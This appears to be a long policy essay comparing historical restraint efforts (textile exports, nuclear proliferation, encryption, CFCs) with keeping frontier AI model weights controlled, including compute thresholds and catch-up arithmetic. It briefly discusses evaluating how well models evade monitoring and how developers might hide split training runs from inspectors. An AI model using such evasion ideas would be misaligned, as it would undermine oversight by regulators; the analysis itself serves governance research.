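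Britain ended the bans because they were doing it more harm than good. In 1824 the committee called the laws on emigration "both unjust and impolitic". According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the committee had found that many British artisans stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they would be punished if they came home, so laws meant to keep skilled workers in Britain were keeping many of them away. Parliament let workers leave that year but kept restricting machinery exports. In Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, a speaker in 1826 described orders worth £20,000 that British machine-makers could not fill, while the most skilled of them emigrated to build the same machines for foreign customers. Parliament removed the last controls in 1843.

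### Bomb designs

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium bomb, which the Americans had not yet tested. The Soviet Union then took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the original.

A chapter by the sociologist MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, first published in 1995 and included in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), explains this delay partly by tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a manual, for example. Engineers could read in Fuchs's papers that shaped blocks of explosive had to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, but they still had to learn how to cast large blocks without flaws and fire them all at the same instant.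 When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number.

Britain had a better start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". The project still took five years. An early plan called for a staff of under 400, but by 1952 the project had more than 5,000. The explosive blocks shrank unevenly as they cooled, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Britain also ended up with a different design, partly because its engineers did not want a bomber to take off with a complete bomb on board.

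These delays also include the time each country needed to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which may have been most of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can separate this from the time lost to missing skill. Another difficulty for their theory is that every other country that had tested a bomb by the time they wrote seems to have succeeded at its first attempt. North Korea's first test, which fell far short of its expected yield, came later, in 2006. The clear failure in their account was American. In 1953 a new weapons laboratory at Livermore, in California, had access to Los Alamos's data and to American stocks of nuclear material, but its first two bombs fizzled. Even this case is ambiguous, because Livermore had chosen to try an unfamiliar material instead of copying Los Alamos.

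The historian Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often, cost more and take longer, but it will not stop. He values the delay because it gives other governments time to act.

The news from Los Alamos that a bomb was possible needed no skill to use. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the Soviet government turned a modest research effort into its top priority in 1945, after the Americans had shown that a bomb could be built. Britain's success in 1952 similarly encouraged the French. Keeping a design secret cannot prevent this, and neither can keeping a model's weights secret if its developer shows the public what the model can do.

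### Centrifuges and the Khan network

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre richer in the lighter uranium that bombs need. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch supplier of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, and in the mid-1970s began work on a plant that first produced weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s. China also reportedly gave Pakistan the design of a bomb it had already tested, but an American official said that Pakistan still took several years to master the design.

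Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to other countries, with very uneven results. Iran bought its first designs and parts in 1987 and announced its first successful enrichment in 2006, though political as well as engineering problems slowed the work. Libya bought complete centrifuges, ordered thousands more and received bomb drawings. When it gave up the programme in 2003, it had not enriched any uranium. Dennis doubts that Libya had anyone who could have used the factory Khan promised, and thinks it would have depended on its supplier for every skill.

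Such obstacles may not last as long as Libya's failure suggests. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department, argues that nearly any country can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or restricted parts. He studied about twenty centrifuge programmes, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with very modest resources. The basic 1960s design became easier to build without any improvement, because ordinary factories advanced until a competent workshop could make a machine that had once required the best engineering in the world. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, so it lasted perhaps 10 to 20 years.

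Kemp argues that Libya's own institutions could not run a research programme. This is compatible with Dennis's view, since an organisation that cannot run experiments will not acquire tacit knowledge either. But on Kemp's account, the obstacle was particular to a few badly run countries. The rest could have built centrifuges, and many did. Most of them have no bomb mainly because of the alliances and low demand described in the previous section.

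Control over material lasted much longer than control over designs. A spy could give a country a drawing in an afternoon, but not 25 kilograms of enriched uranium. Asterisk identifies enriched uranium and plutonium as the limiting factor in making a bomb, and describes how, from 1974, the countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on a list of items they would sell only under international inspection.

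### Encryption

Encryption software resembles model weights more closely, because it is a file that works as soon as somebody runs it. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. In June 1991, the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. A resolution before the Senate had called for communications companies to give the government a way to read messages. Zimmermann wrote in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a court case, that he released PGP because he wanted the public to have encryption before it became illegal.

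PGP soon spread around the world. A foreign user needed only a personal computer and some patience with the instructions. The customs service investigated Zimmermann for three years, until prosecutors dropped the matter in January 1996 (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). Zimmermann thought the investigation had made PGP more popular (*Author's preface to the book*, 1995).

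That book contained PGP's entire source code, the form of the program that programmers write and read. The State Department had already allowed the export of another book of encryption code, but it refused to let the engineer Phil Karn export essentially the same code on a floppy disk. MIT Press printed Zimmermann's book in a typeface that a scanner could read and asked the department whether it could export the book. The department had not answered when Zimmermann made his statement. In 1997 his company repeated the method with a newer version. Hoffman (2020), who worked there, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* that the company's lawyers reasoned that export rules could not forbid the sale of a book. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and published the program outside the United States.

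The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in 1995 by suing the government for the right to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a student. A district court held in 1996 that source code is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, in an opinion by Judge Betty Fletcher that described the rules as a "prepublication licensing scheme" giving officials boundless discretion. That ruling never became binding law, though people often cite it as settling the question. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and that the government loosened the rules before the hearing. The court sent the case back in April 2000. It is still unclear whether courts would treat model weights as speech, as Vagle notes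 in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). The comparison with source code is imperfect, because a programmer can read source code to learn how it works, but nobody can do this with billions of weights.

As a way of keeping strong encryption from foreign governments, criminals or anyone else who badly wanted it, the American controls bought almost no time after 1991. They had more effect on people who did not think about encryption at all. To sell one product abroad, American companies weakened it. The international version of the Netscape web browser used 40-bit keys, of which there are

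2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying them on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The American version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long. Most foreign users took whatever came with the browser, so the controls kept much of the world's ordinary web traffic weakly protected for about five years. They also did lasting damage. Many websites went on supporting the weak keys for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

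The controls ended mostly for commercial reasons. Online shopping needed strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and American companies complained that they were losing customers to protect methods already published in books. The Bernstein case added legal pressure. In January 2000 the government allowed American companies to export most retail encryption after a single review, and let programmers post open source code if they notified the government.

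### Music and film

Record companies and film studios faced the same problem, but they could not keep their files secret because they sold them to the public. In June 1999 Napster began letting people copy songs from one another's computers, and within two years it had tens of millions of users. The companies sued, and Napster shut down its service in July 2001. Users moved to Kazaa and LimeWire, which had no central list of songs for a court to shut down. After further lawsuits Kazaa agreed to pay more than $100 million in 2006, and a judge closed LimeWire in 2010. Copying continued through BitTorrent, in which users who download a file also pass pieces of it to others.

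The studios also tried to protect the file itself, encrypting films on DVD from 1996 and giving the decryption method only to approved makers of players. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two collaborators published a short program that removed the encryption, and the studios never got the program off the internet.

All this failed to stop copying. American revenue from recorded music halved, from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in the mid-2010s, although some of the fall came from people buying single songs instead of albums. But shutting down the large distributors did change how ordinary people behaved. American prosecutors closed Megaupload, which hosted many pirated films, in January 2012, and the economists Brett Danaher and Michael Smith estimated that two studios' digital film revenue rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the next 18 weeks. Apple had opened a cheap legal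 shop for songs in 2003, and Spotify offered nearly all of them for a subscription from 2008. Streaming now brings in most of the industry's revenue.

The companies did not need to stop every copy, because their losses came from millions of casual users. Persuading half of them to pay was worth a great deal, even if the other half found another site. With dangerous uses of AI, most of the harm could come from a few determined people who would find the other site, and closing the main sources of a file works much less well against them than against casual users.

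### How much know-how a model carries

Someone with a bomb design still has to build the bomb, but someone with a model's weights can run them without learning how they were produced. Dennis describes how a laboratory method for copying DNA, the polymerase chain reaction, became similarly easy to use over years. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers then built that skill into a machine, and a new user needed only to learn the machine. With AI, training builds the skill into the weights before the file leaves the developer. A company that downloads K2-Horizon doesn't need to know how to choose 15 trillion tokens of text or recover from a failed training run. It does need some things to run the file, mostly chips, which a later section covers.

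Skill also decays in a way that files do not. Mackenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that if every country gave up nuclear weapons and the last designers died without successors, people would have to reinvent the bomb. Nobody would have to reinvent a model whose weights were on a hard drive, as long as somebody could still build a computer to run it.

A model can also teach. Khariton's engineers could not get answers from Fuchs's papers about why a casting had cracked, but a user can describe an error message to a capable model, get a likely cause, then report back and ask again. For setting up software, including the model itself, this replaces much of the help that once had to come from an experienced colleague. It is less clear how far this works in a laboratory or workshop. Models learn mainly from written material, which by definition leaves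 out tacit knowledge, and they cannot supply manual skill or enriched uranium. But much knowledge counts as tacit only because no one thought it worth writing out for beginners, and a model that answers a beginner's questions could shorten the trial and error that took Britain and Pakistan years. The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to how long an attacker with a strong model would need.

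It remains a better guide to the making of new models. The weights of K2-Horizon do not contain its team's experience of training it, so someone who wanted to build a stronger model would have to acquire that experience, hire people who had it or learn from what the team published. Developers lose this knowledge when employees leave for a competitor, much as Britain lost the water frame. If AI systems come to do most AI research, as Scher thinks they may, the weights will also contain the skill of making models, and a thief could copy it.

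## The conditions that made restraint feasible

Restraint has held for blinding lasers, mostly held for nuclear weapons, and failed for encryption software. The most successful case was a treaty restricting chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and it shows most clearly what can make restraint work.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that do not burn. For decades manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The United States banned CFCs in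 most spray cans in 1978, but industry resisted going further. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), American goods and services worth $28 billion a year involved CFCs in 1987, and the industries concerned insisted that they had no affordable alternative.

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont opposed limits for a decade and then supported them in 1986. The spray-can ban had left American plants with spare capacity, and real CFC prices stayed flat for more than ten years. DuPont had already identified possible substitutes and, as Dialogue Earth notes, in 1980 it patented a process for making the leading one. Substitutes would sell for five to ten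 times as much as CFCs, but few customers would buy them while CFCs were available. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and people in the industry came to see strict American regulation as inevitable. An international limit would bind DuPont's foreign rivals too and create a market for the substitutes.

The treaty of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Substitutes then became available sooner and cost less than companies had forecast. Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year. Governments brought the deadline forward, agreeing that rich countries would stop nearly all production by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010.

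A country outside the treaty could have taken over the production that members gave up. To prevent this, members banned trade in CFCs with nonmembers, and later banned imports of refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from those countries. They also threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Experts concluded in 1993 that detecting such use would cost far more than it was worth. By then South Korea had joined, and the threat was probably one of its reasons. It could have made all the CFCs it needed, but the ban could have threatened its electronics exports, which were worth $13.5 billion in 1989. India and China held out for money, and rich members set up a fund with $240 million for its first three years. The OECD study could not separate the effect of the trade rules from that of the fund.

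In the 1990s smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, some of it disguised as recycled material, which members could still trade. A more serious breach came after 2010, when production should have stopped everywhere. NOAA (2021), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, describes how scientists found it using two networks that measure the air at 13 remote sites. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, but without new production its concentration should have fallen faster and faster. By 2013 the fall had slowed instead, and in 2018 scientists announced that somebody was apparently making CFC-11 again.

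Researchers used wind data to trace plumes of polluted air recorded at two stations in eastern Asia back to their source. Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China* reported that at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. World emissions of the pollutant had risen from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000. In 2019, after the exposure, they fell to 52,000. Scientists had still not located the other sources, because there were too few stations elsewhere.

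Exposing the breach therefore took about five years and depended on instruments that need funding. Members responded by planning more measurements in key regions, according to the University of Bristol. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

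The treaty has still achieved most of its purpose. Every country has ratified it. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that recovery could take up to a decade longer, partly because of emissions of chemicals that the treaty lets factories use as raw materials.

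### Seven conditions

The Montreal Protocol had a lot in its favour, and other cases share some of those advantages. A condition can help to explain success only if somebody could check it without knowing how the attempt turned out. Otherwise we could say that restraint works for technologies that are controllable, which explains nothing. Seven conditions pass this test:

1. Chokepoint: a handful of governments could cut off some input that nobody can do without, such as enriched uranium.
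2. Visible breaches: outsiders would notice a breach without the offender's help, and soon enough to respond. Air samples exposed the CFC-11 factories, but nothing similar exposed the Soviet germ laboratories.
3. Distinguishable uses: an inspector can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one, as with space rockets and nuclear missiles once the missiles stood in silos.
4. Cheap abstention: those who abstain lose little, because the technology offers few benefits or because something else provides them.
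5. Felt harm: the public can already see the harm, or the people who decide would suffer it themselves, for example through retaliation.
6. Know-how that documents do not carry: a competent outsider with complete written instructions would still need years.
7. A stoppable leak: after one actor gets the technology, the next still lacks something essential, so governments can halt the spread there. The Soviet bomb gave no other country any plutonium, whereas one posted copy of PGP was enough for everybody.

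### Other lists

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, drew a similar list from more than three thousand years of attempts to limit weapons. They argue that a limit has to be both desirable and feasible. How desirable it is depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which includes the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the threat to political order. How feasible it is depends on whether the agreement draws a clear line, whether countries can comply and check on one another, and how many of them have to agree. They built on earlier lists of six criteria by Sean Watts and eight by Rebecca Crootof, who both put great weight on how effective the weapon is.

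Much of this matches the seven conditions. States lose little by giving up a weapon of little military value, horribleness is a kind of felt harm, and states can check on one another only if breaches are visible. But the ability to comply is not among the seven, and its absence explains why the rules on submarines failed. Treaties of the 1930s required a submarine to see a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. This usually meant surfacing, where even a lightly armed ship could destroy the submarine. Navies abandoned the rule during the Second World War.

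Scharre and Lamberth also give more weight to the wording of a rule than to what the technology looks like. "No gas" is easy to understand, and complete bans have generally worked better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. In wartime, fear of reprisal mattered much more. Gas is militarily useful, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks that restrict sight and breathing. Germany murdered civilians with gas in the Second World War, but it never used it against countries that could retaliate with gas.

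Their list omits know-how and leaks, which is reasonable for their purpose because most of their cases concern governments limiting weapons they could already build. Leaks matter more when one party keeps a technology from others who want it.

Maas, who surveyed abandoned technologies, lists features that seem to have helped when one country or institution held back by itself. Development was long and its payoff uncertain, there were no profitable products along the way, a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked the technology. Nuclear-powered aircraft had several of these features, including the lack of products to sell during development. When the payoff is uncertain, abstaining means giving up less, and public dislike often comes from harm people have experienced. A single owner can block a technology's spread, but only until a second owner appears. The new condition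 here is the lack of profit along the way. It isn't necessary for restraint, because companies had been making money from CFCs for about half a century before governments phased them out. Maas thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all.

### Eight cases compared

The ratings below apply the seven conditions to four restrictions that held, at least mostly, and four that did not.

| Case | Chokepoint | Visible breaches | Distinguishable uses | Cheap abstention | Felt harm | Know-how not in documents | Stoppable leak | Outcome |
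|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs since 1987 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Held, despite smuggling and secret production |
| Spread of nuclear weapons since 1968 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly held |
| Blinding lasers | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Held |
| Poison gas in the Second World War | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Held between powers able to retaliate |
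| Biological weapons after 1972 | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Soviet Union broke the ban |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Rules collapsed in war |
| British textile machines | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Spread after a delay |
| Strong encryption | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Spread almost at once |

Four conditions separate the restrictions that held from those that failed: breaches were visible, prohibited uses could be distinguished from permitted ones, countries gave up little by abstaining, and people had felt the harm. Every restriction that held met all four at least partly, and every one that failed lacked at least one entirely. The game between two rivals suggests why, since all four conditions reduce what a country gains by racing alone.

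Chokepoints, know-how and stoppable leaks do not distinguish the two groups. Armies could easily have made blinding lasers and gas, but they refrained. These three conditions matter when someone withholds a technology from people who want it, and they seem to affect how long the delay lasts. Encryption met none of them and spread almost at once. Textile machines, which needed skilled mechanics, took about two decades to spread, and the lack of nuclear material has kept some governments from ever getting a bomb. All three cases fit this pattern, though three is a small number and the export bans were only one reason for the textile delay.

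Restrictions also change some of these conditions themselves. DuPont stopped funding its research on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when American regulation looked less likely. Anyone who honestly estimated the cost of giving up CFCs at that time would have wrongly concluded that it was prohibitive, because the prospect of a ban made it worthwhile to develop the substitutes that then made the ban cheap. Governments can also make breaches more visible by paying for monitoring, as they did when they strengthened nuclear inspections in the 1990s.

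No single condition is necessary or sufficient, as cases from inside and outside the table show:

| Condition | Restraint held without it | Restraint failed despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Blinding lasers | North Korea's bomb |
| Visible breaches | Human cloning | Submarine attacks on merchant ships |
| Distinguishable uses | American renunciation of germ weapons | The crossbow |
| Cheap abstention | Germany's exit from nuclear power | Soviet germ weapons |
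| Felt harm | Weapons on the moon | American and Soviet nuclear arsenals |
| Know-how not in documents | CFCs | British textile machines |
| Stoppable leak | Poison gas in the Second World War | Pakistan's bomb |

Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, at least for use against Christians. It was easy to tell from a sword, but it let a commoner with little training kill an armoured knight, and armies were using it widely within a few decades. A 1967 treaty bans weapons on the moon, and it was signed before any had caused harm there. Governments may choose not to stop a leak even when they have some power to do so. In the case of Pakistan's bomb, for example, the United States restored its aid.

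Formal inspections are fairly uncommon, even though it matters that breaches can be seen. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major arms agreements since the Second World War, apart from the nuclear ones, have required verification. One bans chemical weapons. The other limited tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe, and its members have since abandoned it. Many others relied on outside observation, as the naval and missile limits did.

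Restraint can end even when conditions favour it. The naval limits of 1922 arguably met all four conditions that separate the cases above. Warships were easy to see and hard to mistake for anything else, every signatory saved money, and the cost of the earlier arms race was obvious. The limits lasted until Japan, which wanted a fleet equal to those of Britain and the United States, withdrew in the mid-1930s.

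### A small, hand-picked sample

Seven conditions with three possible ratings each allow 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. With so few cases, some set of conditions will nearly always appear to separate success from failure. Raters also know how each case ended, so they may be tempted to describe a technology as hard to control because nobody controlled it.

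Scharre and Lamberth rate a larger sample of 44 attempts at arms control. Six failed outright, three were short-lived, three collapsed later and three have unknown outcomes, which leaves 29 that succeeded at least in part. But they also write that arms control is the exception, and that countries usually compete without any limits. Their list contains only weapons that somebody tried to limit, and governments seldom try when they expect to fail. The success rate of about two thirds is therefore a poor guide to the chances of limiting a technology picked at random.

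The cases aren't independent. Modern bans on chemical and biological weapons built on ancient rules against poison, and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions followed the example of the 1997 ban on landmines. Several successes may therefore reflect one old taboo or one effective campaign.

Whether a restriction counts as successful also depends on when one judges it. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth called the limits on long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons successful, but none is still in force. They also rated the landmine ban generally successful, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia.

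A single counterexample shows that a condition is not necessary, even in a small sample. The claim that four of the conditions matter most is much more fragile. For example, an army could probably stockpile blinding lasers unseen, and rating breaches of the ban on them as invisible for that reason would be enough to break the pattern.

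## Model weights before release: who can produce or obtain them

As long as a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, anyone else who wants the same ability has to train an equally good model, distil the original or steal the weights. How long that takes should depend mostly on the three conditions that seemed to determine the length of delays in the historical cases: a chokepoint, know-how that documents do not convey, and a leak that governments can stop. Private weights meet all three at least partly. They fit the four conditions that favoured restraint between rivals less well.

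| Condition | Private frontier weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Yes, for training | Very few companies make the necessary chips |
| Visible breaches | Partly | A huge data centre is hard to hide, but a modest one is not |
| Distinguishable uses | Partly | Inspectors could measure the size of a training run but could hardly tell a military model from a civilian one |
| Cheap abstention | No | The technology promises both profits and military power |
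| Felt harm | Partly | AI agents have attacked computer systems, but the catastrophes that experts fear have not happened |
| Know-how not in documents | Partly | Training a frontier model takes experience, though developers publish many of their methods |
| Stoppable leak | Partly | A thief or a rival may keep the weights private, but a single publication gives them to everyone |

Private weights are therefore easier to restrict at first than PGP was. But the chokepoint on computing power, the most important factor here, weakens every year as developers learn to train equally good models with less of it.

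### The chip supply chain

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the chips that train large models, and all four rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. In 2025 TSMC took about 70 percent of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking, and its share of the most advanced chips is larger. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix had more than half of that market in 2025.

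A few governments could therefore cut off almost any developer's supply of new chips. China is trying to avoid this by building the whole supply chain itself. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes them with older lithography machines. By late 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly had a prototype EUV machine, but it had not produced a working chip.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to frontier AI development. He expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated for some time, because new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. He therefore thinks it would be much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. Smugglers leave no formal records, and governments that expect a ban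 might stockpile chips in advance or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so governments would know where to find it. But the leading developers do not control most of it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated that OpenAI's research, training and inference used 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest belongs to companies that have never trained a frontier model, and some of them have enough chips to try.

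Computing power differs from enriched uranium, to which Robichaud compares it, because the number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls every year. A supply that is too small today may therefore be enough in a few years. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb depends on physics and has hardly changed since 1945.

### How soon a poorer developer catches up

Suppose that training a certain model costs C today, and that a poorer developer has a budget of B. If the cost falls by a factor of k each year, then after t years it is C/kᵗ. The poorer developer can afford to train the model once C/kᵗ = B, which gives

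t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

Barnett reports estimates of algorithmic progress (the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability) that range from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows the wait in years for three sizes of gap.

| C/B | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

A developer with a hundredth of the money thus waits about one to four years. Because the wait grows logarithmically with the difference in wealth, even a very large difference adds little time. Making the model ten times as expensive for everyone else would add 2.1 years to their wait at k = 3 and about seven months at k = 60.

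The estimates differ so much partly because researchers measure different things. Low estimates mostly count improvements in pre-training. The highest compare the computing power used to train the first model to reach a given level of performance with that used for later models that match it, so they also include what later developers gain by imitation. Some of the apparent savings may only shift computing from training to use. A model that produces a longer chain of intermediate steps can match one trained with more computing power, but it needs more computing power for every answer.

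The formula also assumes that the poorer developer's budget stays fixed. If the budget grows by a factor of g each year, the denominator becomes ln(k) + ln(g). A developer whose budget doubles every year at k = 3 therefore waits 2.6 years for a hundredfold gap to close, as if k were 6. Cheaper chips shorten the wait in the same way.

The wait is also longer than calculated because the cost of the final training run leaves out salaries, data and the failed experiments that taught the team how to train the model. In addition, k describes the best methods anyone has, so costs fall more slowly for a developer that cannot learn its rivals' secrets. Frontier developers have published less about their methods in recent years, which should widen the gap between k and the rate at which such a developer's costs fall.

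The largest error in practice may come from assuming that the first developer used no more computation than it needed. In the data behind its capability index, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an updated version of its R1 model with almost the same score, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. For a gap of about eightfold, the formula gives 23 months at k = 3 and six months at k = 60. DeepSeek took three months, presumably because it already had efficient methods when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude may also be too high.

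Finally, t is the wait for today's model, and by the time it ends the leaders will have a better one. That is somewhat reassuring to a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but not to one worried about an ability that is dangerous in itself, such as designing a virus, because a stronger model elsewhere does not make that ability safer.

### Rules set by computing power

Some laws identify the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced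 the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

California's threshold would therefore miss most of that year's Claude models. A limit on training, such as the "Compute Pause Button" proposal, would have the same problem if it were based on outsiders' estimates of what frontier models need.

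A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in training, so one chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The chips would draw some 45 megawatts, which intelligence services could notice. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 3,200 chips and 4 or 5 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary data centres use.

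A limit also has to fall by a factor of k each year to remain equally strict. A limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after two years if k is 3, and to about 3 × 10²² if k is 60. Nine H100s could perform the smaller amount in 90 days, and Scher knew of no way to find every group of about nine chips. Barnett concludes that governments would have to limit research as well as training for the limits on training to work for more than a few months, and he ranks continued algorithmic progress among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse.

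Developers might also split a large training run among many small groups of chips, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Barnett suggests capping the total memory of unmonitored groups and asking internet providers to look for heavy traffic between them, but he admits that a competent adversary might hide this traffic.

backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need fewer chips than Plan A assumes, secret projects become easier and the pause has to end sooner.

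In a reply, the forum member Vladimir Nesov doubted that the news was so bad. A claim about "most" models leaves room for Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more computation. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods would cut this to a third, so a rival would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. He based these guesses partly on how profitable the models seem to be to run. They still show that the right limit depends on which capability it is meant to prevent.

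Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, is a flawed yardstick, as is computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed shared limits based on pretraining loss, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own figures. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning and create new safety risks.

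Anthropic would instead combine tests of what finished models can do with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing its successors. These are closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can run such tests until the weights exist, and by then somebody could steal them. A limit on computing power is crude but still useful, because regulators can add up chips and running time before training begins.

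### How far behind open-weight models are

The formula implies that most of the world would wait years for a frontier capability if every developer had to catch up on its own. Open-weight models with such capabilities have arrived much sooner. Three groups have measured the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its first appearance in an open-weight one.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for a technically minded beginner to problems for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's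 V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

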